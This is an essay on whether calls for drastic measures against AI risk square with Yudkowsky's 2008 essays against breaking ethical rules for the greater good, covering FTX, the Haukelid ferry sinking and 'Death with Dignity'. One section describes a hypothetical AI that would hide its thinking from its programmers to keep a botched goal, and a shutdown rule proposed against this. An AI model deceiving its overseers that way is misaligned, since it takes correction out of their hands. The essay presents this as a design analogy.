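# Is AI-Risk Advocacy Consistent with the Rationalist Warnings Against Desperate Measures?

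## What do the rationalist warnings against crossing ethical lines say?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI). He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit formerly called the Singularity Institute, and started LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning well and avoiding predictable errors of judgement. Its writers and readers, along with people in a wider circle of blogs and meet-up groups, call themselves rationalists. Many of them fear superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. They think its goals could easily differ from the ones its makers intended, and that it could kill everyone while pursuing them. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already described the stakes as the future of humanity.

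In October 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays arguing that people should keep to certain ethical rules even when breaking them seems to serve the greater good. He and others who fear extinction from AI have since called for drastic steps, including a worldwide limit on computing power backed by military force, and critics say these calls are inconsistent with the essays. Whether the critics are right depends on what the essays forbid, whom the rules apply to, and the reasons Yudkowsky gives for them.

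Two of the essays contain most of the argument. Yudkowsky published *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* in the middle of that month and *Ethical Injunctions* on 20 October, both on the blog Overcoming Bias, and LessWrong now hosts them. Rationalists still refer to them. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a large donor to effective altruism, collapsed amid allegations of fraud. Several writers in that movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, linked to the essay on ends and means in their posts about the affair. Commenters on LessWrong were still linking to it in April 2026.

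### Corrupted hardware

The argument starts from a guess about human evolution. People who gain power over a group tend to use it for themselves and their families, and over many generations this would have left them with more descendants. But someone who openly asked for power for that purpose would find few followers, and humans are not very good liars. Natural selection could therefore have favoured people who sincerely believe that the present rulers are corrupt and that the group would do better under new leadership, preferably their own. Once such a reformer is in charge, other evolved tendencies lead him to behave much like the ruler he threw out, even though he never planned to.

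Yudkowsky generalises the pattern, saying that humans may have evolved to believe they are doing something to benefit others, while doing it triggers further behaviour that benefits themselves. He calls a brain with this history "corrupted hardware".

He concludes that when seizing power seems righteous, that is only weak evidence that it will help people. Normally, if an act seems likely to help people, that is some reason to think it will. But a brain of this kind would make seizing power look righteous whether or not the group stood to gain. People with such a brain can't spot the bias by looking inward, because its output feels like a plain fact about the world.

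Yudkowsky's remedy is to describe the behaviour that the bias produces and then forbid it. One of the resulting rules is not to murder "even for the good of the tribe". Another is not to cheat your way into power even when doing so would bring the tribe a net benefit. The wording sounds odd, and he considers a milder version that would apply only when the benefit *seems* real. He points out that people would then say that in their case the benefit is real, an answer that does not exempt them under the strict wording.

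The essay offers little evidence for the evolutionary story. Yudkowsky cites no studies of people before and after they gained power, and he mentions "historical statistics" without giving any figures. In 2001 he relied more on history, pointing to the many occasions when somebody said that a global benefit justified a local violation of principle and the benefit then failed to appear, but he gave no count there either. Still, the case for the rules depends on whether people who feel justified in crossing a line are wrong most of the time, whatever the cause, and not on whether the evolutionary story is right in detail.

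### How a fairly good judge can be wrong most of the time

Yudkowsky states the idea more exactly in the 2001 paper. He defines an ethical injunction as a rule with no preconditions for breaking it because, he says, a mistaken violation is more probable than a correct one. He presents this as applying Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to events in a person's own mind. The evidence is the thought "the end justifies the means", and the relevant probability is how often that thought is true when a human has it.

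An example with invented numbers, which are not Yudkowsky's, shows how the formula works. Suppose people are tempted 100,000 times to break a serious rule for a good cause, and that doing so would be justified in only 1 in 1,000 cases. Suppose also that they judge these cases fairly well, approving 90% of the justified transgressions and only 5% of the unjustified ones.

| Illustrative figures | Justified | Unjustified | Total |
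|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Transgressions the mind approves | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |

Of the 5,085 transgressions that people approve, 90 are justified, or about 1.8%. A person's approval raises the chance that the act is right from 0.1% to 1.8%, which is still far too low to rely on. A person who acted on every such approval would do wrong about 55 times for each time they did right.

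The result depends mostly on how rare justified transgressions are and how often people approve unjustified ones. If people wrongly approved 1% of the unjustified cases instead of 5%, an approved transgression would be justified about 8% of the time. To reach even odds, they would have to wrongly approve only roughly 1 in 1,100 unjustified cases. In the 2001 paper, Yudkowsky goes further than the example and writes that nothing ties the feeling of being justified to actually being justified. If that is literally true, people approve justified and unjustified transgressions at the same rate, and an approved transgression still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being justified.

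The same reasoning applies to people who believe they are exceptions. Their belief that they can safely reason about ends and means where others cannot also arises in a human mind, and according to Yudkowsky, it too has often had little to do with reality.

The example has one serious gap, which is that it counts cases without weighing how much good or harm each one does. On these numbers, if a justified transgression did more than about 55 times as much good as an unjustified one did harm, acting on approval would do more good than harm on average. Someone who thinks the survival of humanity is at stake will claim a ratio far above 55. But the estimate of how much good the act would do comes from the same brain as the approval, and a bias that can make theft look noble can presumably also make the benefits look enormous.

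### Consequentialism, one level up

Yudkowsky defends the prohibitions as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, and he says outright that he does not regard them as right in themselves. He argues that humans get awful results when they decide case by case whether the end justifies the means, so someone who cares about results should adopt rules instead. He describes this as consequentialist reasoning "at one meta-level up", because the person is now judging the method of deciding by its results.

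Yudkowsky applies the position to a familiar thought experiment, which asks whether it would be right to push one person in front of a train if that were the only way to stop it from killing five others. He suggests the reply that the scenario requires the person deciding to *know* that the push will save five lives and that nothing else will, and no human being can know that. He then admits that this reply seems to him like a dodge, since people can face such choices in real life. He still tries to keep to the ordinary prohibitions, and says that he does not push people in front of trains or steal from banks to fund his altruistic projects.

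A reader commented under *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that the idea had a precedent in academic philosophy. The British philosopher R. M. Hare had distinguished everyday moral thinking, in which people follow rules they have learned, from a critical kind that weighs consequences directly. Hare thought a being with perfect knowledge and no partiality could use the critical kind all the time, but that humans should mostly follow the rules.

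In Yudkowsky's version, a well-designed AI takes the place of that perfect being. If such an AI concluded that it should sacrifice one person to save five, after allowing for the effect on any humans who saw or heard of it, he would not take this as a sign that something had gone wrong. He would expect a superintelligence to find a better third option, but he does not demand that it obey the human rule. He argues that the tendency of power to corrupt is a specific biological adaptation, which would not arise by itself in a computer program.

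He also imagines minds with the opposite bias, which exaggerate the harm their self-interested acts do to others. They would need a rule to benefit themselves even when this seemed to hurt the tribe. Without it, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. The right rule for a mind therefore depends on the direction of its bias.

The evolutionary story matters here, although it doesn't matter to the case for the human rules. If people grab power only because of an adaptation peculiar to their ancestry, a machine without that ancestry has no such tendency to correct. But an AI with slightly wrong goals might seek power simply because it is useful for almost any goal. Yudkowsky exempted an AI whose designers got its goals right and whose estimates are well calibrated, but he did not claim that anyone knew how to build one.

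### Black-swan bets

*Ethical Injunctions* adds a separate reason for keeping to rules, one that would apply even to someone with no selfish bias. Yudkowsky describes "black-swan bets", acts that usually seem to work but occasionally fail disastrously for reasons the person deciding had not considered. He thinks people should refuse the kinds of act that history has shown to be such bets, even when they calculate that the act is worthwhile, because their calculation omits what will go wrong.

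Such bets are hard to learn from because they mostly succeed. In another invented case, an act gains 1 on 99 occasions out of 100 and loses 1,000 on the other, for an average loss of about 9 per attempt. Yet roughly 82% of people who have tried it twenty times will have seen only gains, and they will sincerely report that it works.

Yudkowsky's main example is self-deception. A comforting false belief may do someone good for years, until they find a lump and pray about it instead of seeing a doctor. The harm from that one decision outweighs all the earlier comfort. He considers self-deception a worse bet than lying to others, because a liar knows the truth and can estimate the consequences of being found out, while people who have deceived themselves can no longer estimate the risk. He grants that many people have been better off with some false belief, much as some lottery tickets win, but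 says nobody can tell in advance which beliefs will help.

### The AI that shuts itself down

Yudkowsky uses an example from AI design to explain how it could make sense to refuse to do what one has concluded is right. In it, programmers are partway through building an AI that can rewrite its own code, and they have not finished setting its goals. A mistake leaves the AI with the aim of covering the universe in tiny molecular smiley faces. The AI would not want anyone to correct this aim, and if it were clever enough, it would also realize that hiding its thoughts from the programmers would help.

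From the programmers' perspective, an AI's decision to deceive them is strong evidence that they botched its goals. Yudkowsky therefore proposes a rule that if the AI ever decides it should deceive its programmers, it carries out a controlled shutdown instead. While its goals were still sound, the AI would have reason to keep this rule when revising itself, because it would understand that a later version that chose deception had probably malfunctioned.

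The shutdown has to be automatic, because an AI that has already gone wrong would prefer its own goal, such as a universe of smiley faces, to switching itself off. So the design must not let it work out again what is best. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not have the mathematics for such a system and called it, for the time being, "only a dream".

The essay is about human ethics and uses the AI as an analogy. The AI's decision to deceive corresponds to a human concluding that it would be right to murder an innocent person who has helped them. Yudkowsky advises anyone who reaches such a conclusion to stop and treat it as a symptom of an earlier mistake in their reasoning, even if they cannot find the mistake.

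The 2001 paper reconciles the model with the claim that a well-designed AI needs no such rules. Yudkowsky wrote that humans need injunctions because of known biases, while an AI needs them only as long as it may be stupid or incomplete. His example was a rule that an AI must never hide its actions or thinking from its programmers. He expected a sufficiently advanced and trustworthy AI to outgrow that rule, but a young one could not be allowed to decide for itself that it had done so.

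### Why not simply redo the sum?

Yudkowsky himself raises the obvious objection that a rational person who has learned about corrupted hardware and black-swan bets can include both in the calculation. If robbing a bank still comes out ahead after a suitable discount for bias and unforeseen disaster, the objection goes, then robbing the bank is the rational choice. His first reply is that this argument is a prime example of the cleverness he is warning against.

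The more substantial part of his answer returns to the AI. If an AI had just decided to turn the Earth into paperclips, its makers would want it to shut down, not review that decision in light of the warnings it had been given. "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" he asks. The earlier invented figures show how the correction can fail. A would-be bank robber knows about false approvals and allows for them, but he thinks he is unusually careful and puts his own rate of false approvals at 1 in 2,000 when it is really 1 in 20. He calculates a 64% chance that the robbery is justified, when the true figure is still 1.8%. He has followed the recommended procedure, but his bias has distorted the number he used to correct for it.

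Yudkowsky says that the moment of temptation is the wrong time for people to find out whether they are wiser than the rules they grew up with, though he does not claim that they never can be. In 2001 he had illustrated this with the habit of leaving early for the airport. A traveller who recalculates the safety margin while wanting five more minutes with their email will tend to miss the flight. He added that a commitment with a known escape clause binds the person who made it much less, and that other people trust it less because they expect that person to use the clause whenever the commitment becomes inconvenient.

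He also offers evidence from his own experience. Ethical inhibitions that he describes as naive helped him recover from deep mistakes he did not know he was making. The people who came to him with arguments for revising their ethics always wanted to relax the rules, whereas his own rules had become stricter than the ones he was taught. If these people had been following the arguments wherever they led, at least some would probably have ended up with a stricter rule. His impression of the people who approached him cannot establish much about people in general, but it fits the theory of corrupted hardware.

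It is less clear how far the refusal to recalculate extends. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether he can endorse injunctions that bind no matter what a person knows, and he declines to condemn a deadly act of wartime sabotage.

### Which acts, and whose?

Between them the two essays name a handful of things that people should not do for a good cause:

- murder, including the murder of one innocent person to save several others;
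- robbing banks, whether for "the greater good" in general or to pay for altruistic projects;
- cheating to gain power;
- lying to win support for the cause;
- deceiving oneself.

The rule against lying applies directly to AI-risk advocacy. People had urged Yudkowsky to lie about the Singularity, the point at which AI was expected to surpass humans and change the world very fast, because lies would attract more supporters. He replied that they had no idea of the risks, because someone who tells a lie must keep protecting it from every truth that might expose it and every method of finding the truth. So he applied at least one of these rules to his own movement from the beginning.

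Everything on the list is something a person does on their own judgement, or at most with a few allies. Yudkowsky presents even the wartime sabotage as a choice facing the saboteurs, and he does not discuss when a state may go to war or what it may do through policing, treaties or legislation. The rule about power forbids *cheating* to get it, so it does not rule out gaining power through elections or lawful appointment. He mentions public authority once, in passing, when he remarks in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* that every legal system embodies some answer, even if unwritten, to how many innocent people it may jail in order to catch the guilty. He uses this to argue that people cannot avoid hard trade-offs, and he does not suggest that courts should stop jailing people.

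The reasons behind the rules apply to more cases than the list covers. Presidents, generals and treaty negotiators have the same evolved brains as bank robbers, and a government can make a black-swan bet with far more at stake than any individual could. Elections, courts and published laws might catch enough of these errors for a state to use force where a private person must not. The 2008 essays do not discuss that possibility, but the later defence of lawful force depends on it.

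## Do the warnings allow exceptions when the stakes are very high?

An ethical rule that lapses whenever the world is at stake cannot restrain people who believe that it is. Yudkowsky and many of his readers believe that AI puts the world at stake, so the 2008 warnings can restrain them only if the rules hold even then. He is strict about lying and breaking promises even at those stakes, but less sure about killing.

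### The ferry Hydro

Yudkowsky himself raises the hardest case in *Ethical Injunctions*. Almost immediately after ruling out the murder of an innocent person who has helped you, he describes Norwegian saboteurs who came very close to committing such a murder. During the Second World War, Germany was getting heavy water from a captured plant in Norway. Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen that slows neutrons and so helps sustain a nuclear chain reaction. One shipment for the German atomic programme was to cross a lake on a civilian ferry, the *Hydro*.

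Knut Haukelid and three others slipped aboard the ferry to sabotage it, and its watchman discovered them. Haukelid told him they were escaping the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, and the watchman agreed at once to overlook them. Haukelid considered warning him but decided this might endanger the mission, so he only thanked him and shook his hand. The ferry sank in the deepest part of the lake. Eighteen people died and twenty-nine survived.

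Yudkowsky leaves open whether this was a good move. He thinks Germany would very likely have failed to get the bomb anyway. He hopes desperately never to face such a choice, but in the end he "can't say a word against it".

This verdict is hard to fit with the rest of the essay. Yudkowsky compares a transgression that turns out for the best to a winning lottery ticket, which nobody was justified in buying. By that standard Haukelid was not justified in sinking the ferry, and if Germany's bomb project would have failed anyway, the sinking did not even turn out for the best. Yudkowsky doesn't make this criticism, so the ferry is an exception that his theory doesn't explain.

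Haukelid was not acting entirely on his own judgement, either. According to PBS's *Knut Haukelid*, he had trained with the Special Operations Executive, Britain's wartime sabotage service, and earned the Distinguished Service Order, a British military decoration, for planting the bombs. Yudkowsky mentions none of this, so he can't have meant it as the reason for making an exception for Haukelid, though someone looking for a principle behind the exception might well start with his military role.

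Yudkowsky leaves a similar gap when he doubts rules that bind no matter what a person knows, explaining that the universe isn't kind enough for him to trust them. This doubt concerns a person's evidence, not the size of the stakes. It might excuse someone with overwhelming evidence that only a killing would prevent a disaster, but it wouldn't excuse someone with ordinary evidence, however large the disaster. Yudkowsky does not say how much evidence would be enough.

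He is much clearer about the people who come to him looking for exceptions. He says they give up their ethics at the first opportunity, looking grave and solemn, and never search a second and third time for an alternative. He thinks someone who has really understood the reasons for ethics mostly keeps refusing to do the same things as before. But his contempt for people who transgress too eagerly doesn't settle what he would say to someone who had searched three times and found no alternative.

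### Promises that have no price

Yudkowsky returned to the question the next day, 21 October 2008, in *Prices or Bindings*. People will break a rule that has a price if the reward is large enough, but they keep a binding whatever the consequences. He first treats the ferry as a matter of price. If Haukelid sold his soul, Yudkowsky writes, he held out for the end of the Nazi atomic programme, whereas many people sell theirs for a bagel. The bagel refers to a man who left bagels in offices with an unguarded cashbox and found that people didn't pay for about 11% of them. Yudkowsky doubts that raising people's price would be enough.

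He then defends a remark he attributes to the German philosopher Fichte, who said he would not break his word even to save humanity. Critics had taken this as vanity, as if Fichte cared more about his own purity than about everyone else's life. Yudkowsky thinks they missed the point, and gives the example of a Catholic priest who learns in confession that a serial killer plans to kill again. The priest should keep the secret, Yudkowsky says, because the killer would never have confessed to someone who might report him, and the priest would then have had no chance to talk him out of killing again.

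Some invented figures, again not Yudkowsky's, show how this can work. Suppose that 100 people are each planning a murder. If priests never report a confession, 60 of the 100 confess and the priests dissuade 15. If priests do report planned murders, only 3 confess, and the police stop all 3. The strict rule prevents five times as many murders, even though a priest hearing one of these confessions would be more likely to prevent that murder by calling the police. If every murder were a hundred times as deadly, each rule would save a hundred times as many lives, and the strict rule would still save five times as many as the other.

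Yudkowsky says the logic keeps the same structure even when the survival of the world is at stake. He imagines a visitor who tells a rationalist confessor that he will wipe out humanity tomorrow with something he made in a biology lab. Even here, Yudkowsky does not find it obvious that the confessor should tell anyone. He compares the situation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. The visitor has already cooperated by confiding, because he expected the confessor to cooperate too.

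The argument also covers lying. If others can guess that someone would lie to save the world, they will stop believing that person when the world is at stake. Yudkowsky concludes that if he would abandon all his ethics in that situation, he would have no ethics at all.

Readers doubted Yudkowsky's claim that he wouldn't break an oath to save the world. One commenter on *Prices or Bindings* pointed out that someone who would secretly break it has every reason to claim the same, so the claim is weak evidence. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this objection. He wrote that pretending to be trustworthy is a poor signal, because the person deciding whether to confide can follow the same reasoning, and he hoped that brain scans might one day let people prove their commitments.

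The argument came up again in 2012, when MinibearRex reposted the essay on LessWrong for discussion in *Seq Rerun Prices or Bindings*. One commenter argued that Yudkowsky would break his word to save the world, and that he kept it only with people clever enough to predict what he would do, because with them keeping it was the best way to save the world. Another asked how people could tell whether they were that clever or just thought so. Commenters also disagreed about whether stupid promises bind. One objected to adding an unspoken clause to every promise that cancels it if the speaker later thinks it was stupid, because such promises would be too weak to be of much use.

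The reasoning about trust is strong where other people rely on a commitment and can predict whether someone will keep it, but much weaker when applied to a killing that breaks no promise. A reader of *Prices or Bindings* raised this difference by asking what Yudkowsky would say if Haukelid had had to promise not to harm the ship in order to get aboard. The real case comes close to this. Haukelid lied to the watchman to protect a mission with enormous stakes, and the lie worked because the watchman believed him. If Yudkowsky cannot say a word against Haukelid, he apparently cannot object to that lie either.

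### Whether larger stakes change the sum

In the comments on *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, a reader asked whether the answer would change if killing one person saved 500, or saved 3^^^^3, a number too large to write out in full. Another reader replied that with so many lives at stake, it is even more important not to rely on a possibly corrupted feeling that the plan will work.

That reply makes sense if a mistake can also doom the world, though it sounds backwards because a larger benefit normally justifies accepting a lower chance of success. In the earlier invented example, only about 1.8% of the transgressions that people approve are justified. Suppose a justified one raises humanity's chance of survival by 1 percentage point, while an unjustified one lowers it by 0.1 points, perhaps by discrediting people who were working on the problem. Each approved transgression then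 lowers the chance of survival by about 0.08 points on average. The number of lives that depend on survival doesn't change whether the average effect is harmful, because it multiplies the gains and losses equally.

This works only when the losses grow with the stakes. If an unjustified act harms only its immediate victim, a large enough benefit will outweigh the harm. One reader suspected that the whole essay was a way to avoid this kind of arithmetic, which implies that people should happily kill 10,000 for a 10% chance of saving a million. On average, that would save ten times as many people as it killed. Another reader replied by asking how the first would then explain Stalin and Mao.

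### Relatives in moral philosophy

Deontological moral theories forbid some acts even when those acts would have the best results. A reader summarized the 2008 argument as a consequentialist case for accepting deontology. Philosophers had already combined the two in several ways.

The nearest parallel is R. M. Hare's two-level utilitarianism, which combines everyday rules with critical thinking about consequences. Hare let people use critical thinking to choose their rules, and also to decide what to do when the rules conflict or a case is very unusual. The threatened extinction of humanity would surely count as unusual. He warned that people under pressure tend to distort the facts in their own favour, but he still allowed them to depart from the rules. Yudkowsky trusts people less and, as his shutdown rule for the AI suggests, would not let them reconsider the consequences once they are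 tempted to break the rules.

Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Yudkowsky doesn't define wrongness this way, since he allows that a forbidden act might actually be right. Rule consequentialism doesn't settle the problem of high stakes either. The British philosopher Brad Hooker, who developed one of its best-known versions, includes a duty to prevent disasters among the ideal rules, and this duty can override the others. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone could appeal to it.

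Threshold deontologists explicitly allow exceptions, saying that people must keep a rule only until the harm of keeping it passes a certain level. Suppose people may break the rule against killing when a million lives depend on it. The world has about 8 billion people, so anyone who thinks a killing has even a 1 in 8,000 chance of preventing extinction has reached the threshold. A threshold that seems very high in ordinary life therefore gives almost no protection against people who think that extinction is near. Yudkowsky's treatment of the ferry looks a little like threshold deontology, but he never names a threshold, and he rejects one in his argument about promises.

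In *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander, whom many rationalists read, tries to work out where such rules come from. He gives two reasons against assassinating elected leaders. The first is that the assassin has probably misjudged the results, which is close to Yudkowsky's argument from bias. The second, unlike Yudkowsky's, applies even to brilliant forecasters who have judged the results correctly. Far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than really are, so the only stable arrangement is for all of them, including the real ones, to refuse to act on their forecasts.

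But Alexander also needs exceptions. He doesn't think Ukraine should disband its army just because the world would be better if every country did. He suggests that people may break a rule when their enemies already break it and keeping it would mean certain defeat. He imagines other bloggers spreading misinformation, and losing 10% of his subscriptions as a result. He thinks that loss is too small to justify doing the same, but he doesn't know how large a loss would justify it, or whether he believes any would.

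*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply on LessWrong, instead treats people whose beliefs lead them far from a rule as having first left a coalition of people who follow it. On this view, someone who kills because the world is at stake has left the coalition rather than used an exemption within it, and the remaining members have no reason to trust them as a member.

### What readers did with the rules

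LessWrong users had to apply the essays to AI in spring 2011, in a thread called *Sarah Connor and Existential Risk*. In one of the *Terminator* films, the heroine, Sarah Connor, sets out to kill an engineer whose work will lead to a murderous AI. The original poster argued that someone careless would probably build a powerful AI before anyone careful did. They called the only solution they could see "morally abhorrent" and asked for a better one. Several readers wanted the post deleted, and the poster removed most of it.

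Commenters linked to both of Yudkowsky's essays. One reply, which another reader credited to the AI-risk researcher Carl Shulman, rejected violence mainly because it would almost certainly make humanity's prospects worse. Another commenter used the corrupted-hardware argument. They wrote that countless people have thought they must kill some nonviolent person to save the world, and that there is no evidence that any of them were right.

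Someone then quoted Yudkowsky's line that a bad argument should get a counterargument and never a bullet. A dissenter approved of the sentiment but said that taking it literally "when the world is at stake" could get everybody killed. The reply, based on the reasoning about promises, was that if people know someone has no ethics when the world is at stake, even allies will stop trusting that person once they think the world is at stake, which could also get everybody killed.

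The dissenter still ranked *Ethical Injunctions* as the second most valuable post on the site. They said they were not qualified to decide on drastic measures and would at most alert the intelligence services and competent AI researchers. If force became necessary, they expected a state to use it. Another commenter objected that the CIA consists of fallible humans with the same corrupted hardware, and recalled that in 1962 and 1983 the world had come within a single human decision of nuclear war. Even the person who argued most openly for an exception did not claim it for private individuals, and the others disputed whether officials should have it.

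The collapse of FTX tested the rule against stealing for a good cause. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supported efforts to prevent human extinction, among other causes, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. The case resembled Yudkowsky's example of robbing banks to fund altruistic projects. On 10 November 2022, while the exchange was still failing, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum titled "We must be very clear: fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable" linked to *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*. The post reached a score of 713 from readers' votes. Eight days later, another post took its title, "Reflective Consequentialism", from Yudkowsky's phrase for his position.

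The title of the first post makes no exception for a sufficiently good cause, and the post's score suggests that many readers agreed. But the exchange was already collapsing by then, harming its customers and the movement's reputation. Readers could easily condemn the alleged fraud for its results alone, so the votes are weak evidence of how they would judge a theft that funded humanity's survival and was never discovered.

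## What did "Death with Dignity" say about acting out of desperation?

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that MIRI had tried and failed to solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting a very capable AI to want what its makers intend, and that humanity would not solve it or even put up much of a fight. If researchers one day found hints that an AI was planning to deceive its operators, he expected their managers to press on, because the evidence would be uncertain and rival companies would be close behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, both held back, he thought Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

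In 2008 Yudkowsky warned people who hoped to do good by breaking a rule. In "Death with Dignity" he also wrote for people who might conclude they had nothing left to lose, and he spent much of the post answering imagined questions from them.

The date left readers unsure how seriously to take Yudkowsky. When the questioner asks at the end whether the post is an April Fool's joke, he replies "Why, of course!", then calls it a preview of what he might have to say if matters ever got that desperate. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and this last answer were jokes. The pessimism was sincere, though not everyone at MIRI felt it as strongly. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 66% and 98%.

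One commenter objected that the joke answer was a lie if Yudkowsky thought things were already desperate. Yudkowsky replied that people who lie intend to deceive, and that 1 April is an unusually good day for saying false things without being a liar. But several readers said they could not tell what he believed, and he had introduced the answer as an easy way out for people who might panic. This is a minor matter, but it fits poorly with the post's advice not to lie to keep others calm.

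### Counting survival in bits

Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the measure is:

log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*))

When the odds double, this number rises by one, and Yudkowsky calls that one bit of dignity. The same gain in bits can mean very different gains in probability:

| Chance of survival before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
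|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 1 in 2 | 2 in 3 | 16.7 | 1.00 |

Yudkowsky measures dignity in bits, using humanity's log odds of survival, partly to keep people motivated. Someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed may see little point in doubling its chances, which he describes as raising them from 0% to 0%. Measured in bits, the same work looks as valuable as it would if the chance of survival were 50%. He also advises people to set their hearts on dignity instead of survival, because they can actually get it.

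A commenter pointed out that taking the formula literally can lead someone to choose the worse of two plans. Suppose a coin toss decides whether one plan gives a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, while another plan guarantees a 0.5% chance. The first plan is better, because its overall chance is 0.55%. But anyone who averages the log odds will rate it as equal to a guaranteed chance of about 0.32%, and so choose the second. Yudkowsky replied that people should aim for the plain probability in the long run and use bits to guide choices in the short run. He compared this to betting only part of one's money at a time. A gambler who expects more chances to bet should turn down a bet with a 51% chance of doubling his money and a 49% chance of bankrupting him.

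If a desperate plan destroys humanity's last chances, it also destroys every later opportunity to improve them, so anyone who expects such opportunities should be wary of staking everything on one attempt.

### Why despair is no excuse

The imagined questioner proposes acting as if a clever scheme will work, because if it can't work everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky answers that this person has stepped out of reality into a world that is easier to save. He adds that people rarely do this just once. Whenever they meet another unwelcome fact, they say it would doom them if true, so they may as well assume it is false. If each assumption independently had a 10% chance of being true, someone who made four would be planning for a world with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

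He also expects such schemes to turn out much worse than they look. In a field as new and unforgiving as advanced AI, he writes, a plan that seems at first to have a 40% chance of working has no chance in real life. Most of these schemes do active harm, because their inventors dismissed the objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. They also draw people away from more realistic work that would put humanity in a better position if some unexpected hope appeared.

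The questioner next suggests lying to the public about how much hope there is, to keep people calm and raise money. Yudkowsky replies that if good people lied, nobody could learn anything from what they said, and they could no longer coordinate with each other or with anyone else. If an opportunity did come up, they would need to persuade the people they had misled.

Yudkowsky also returns to his old example of robbing banks. When asked to rob a bank and give the money to the poor, some people immediately think of consequences such as insurance costs, the chance of getting caught, and what would happen if everyone with a good cause did the same. Others count only the help to the poor as a consequence, and treat everything else as an argument against judging acts by their consequences. Yudkowsky tells the second group to stop calculating and ask informally whether the behaviour is good or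 bad.

Yudkowsky applies the argument to himself and says, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." He will not do anything extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world, and he is sure that no such act would. He therefore considers himself a relatively safe person to be near as the world ends, but he asks readers not to treat this as a promise to play nice.

This commitment is weaker than the one in his 2008 essay on promises, where he argued for keeping some promises even with the world at stake. Here he concedes that there might be an argument about breaking one's ethics if the world were actually going to be saved, but he holds back because he predicts that it won't be. This argument gives no reason for restraint to someone who agrees with all of it but becomes convinced that one particular crime is the exception.

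Yudkowsky comes closer to the older rule when the questioner asks what he will do if, in desperation, he falls for a bad scheme that looks like hope. He answers that he knows a less wary person would fall for it, and that he chooses to do something else. As in the 2008 essays, he treats the conviction that a terrible act will work as a sign that something is wrong with his own thinking.

### "A cornered rat should always fight"

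A commenter tested this advice by asking about strategies that people had rejected as too risky, adding, "A cornered rat should always fight." Yudkowsky asked whether those strategies had serious downsides if they failed. He said he was much happier with long shots that wouldn't wipe out the futures that still had hope if they failed.

The reader admitted that most of them did have such downsides, but had some hope for widespread propaganda. The reader also listed ways for people to coordinate against AI:

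- a cartel to stop companies from racing each other;
- an indefinite halt to the supply chains for computer chips;
- sanctions against people who make AI more capable;
- deliberately undoing a few years of progress in computing.

Yudkowsky asked whether these measures would succeed and whether the world would then be saved, rather than calling them immoral. The reader answered only that they would buy time. Yudkowsky later advocated limits on computing power himself.

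The reader then suggested wiring an electrode into one researcher's pleasure centres, handing a colleague the controls, and giving them both methamphetamine and LSD. Yudkowsky asked whether the plan was to do something bad when everybody would almost certainly die anyway, even if it worked. He said people who throw away their ethics wrongly assume they must be getting something in return, and that they damage the reputations of others who are gathering resources and watching for the first signs of real hope.

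Elsewhere in the thread, someone argued for breaking moral rules whenever this added "say, +1e-5 odds of success". Treated as a probability, that is 1 in 100,000. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save 80,000 lives on average, so breaking the rules can seem hard to refuse. A reply pointed out that most people misjudge gains of this size and even tend to get the sign wrong, mistaking a harmful plan for a helpful one.

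A plan with such a small supposed gain can easily do more harm than good. Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of survival, and a plan that raises that chance by 1 in 100,000 also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a scandal. If the scandal would cut the chance of survival from 5% to 3%, the average loss is 2 in 100,000, twice the gain. To know whether the plan would help on average, the planner would have to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 risk of scandal from a 1 in 3,000 risk. Hardly anyone can do that for something nobody has tried before.

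A plan with larger effects can fail the same test. Suppose it has a 1% chance of adding one bit of dignity and a 20% chance of losing half a bit because allies, donors and recruits turn away from the cause. The expected result is 0.01 × 1 − 0.20 × 0.5 = −0.09 bits. If humanity began with a 1 in 10,000 chance of survival, the plan would reduce that chance by about 5% on average. To break even in bits, the risk of discredit would have to fall to 2%, or the chance of success rise to 10%.

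Readers gave an example of how something that seems to reduce the risk from AI could increase it. One imagined that a third world war might be a great thing, because each side would bomb the other's data centres and chip factories. Another replied that governments at war would spend trillions of dollars racing to build AI first, so everyone would die sooner.

In a discussion of whether human extinction could be better than a future of endless torture, one commenter objected to this way of arguing. They said that talk of side effects sometimes sounded like a search for reasons to keep popular moral rules, and that people easily stop looking for further effects once they reach the conclusion they want. The commenter accepted that the rules are useful and that breaking them usually has foreseeable bad results, but thought that someone who really follows rules could use talk of consequences to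 keep claiming to be a utilitarian.

The criticism has some force against Yudkowsky's post. He claims that no extreme and unethical act would save the world, but he doesn't go through the possible acts to show it, and the claim is convenient for someone who already wants to avoid such acts. The criticism has less force against his 2008 argument, because there he openly recommended keeping the rules even when a calculation favours breaking them.

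### How readers took the gloom

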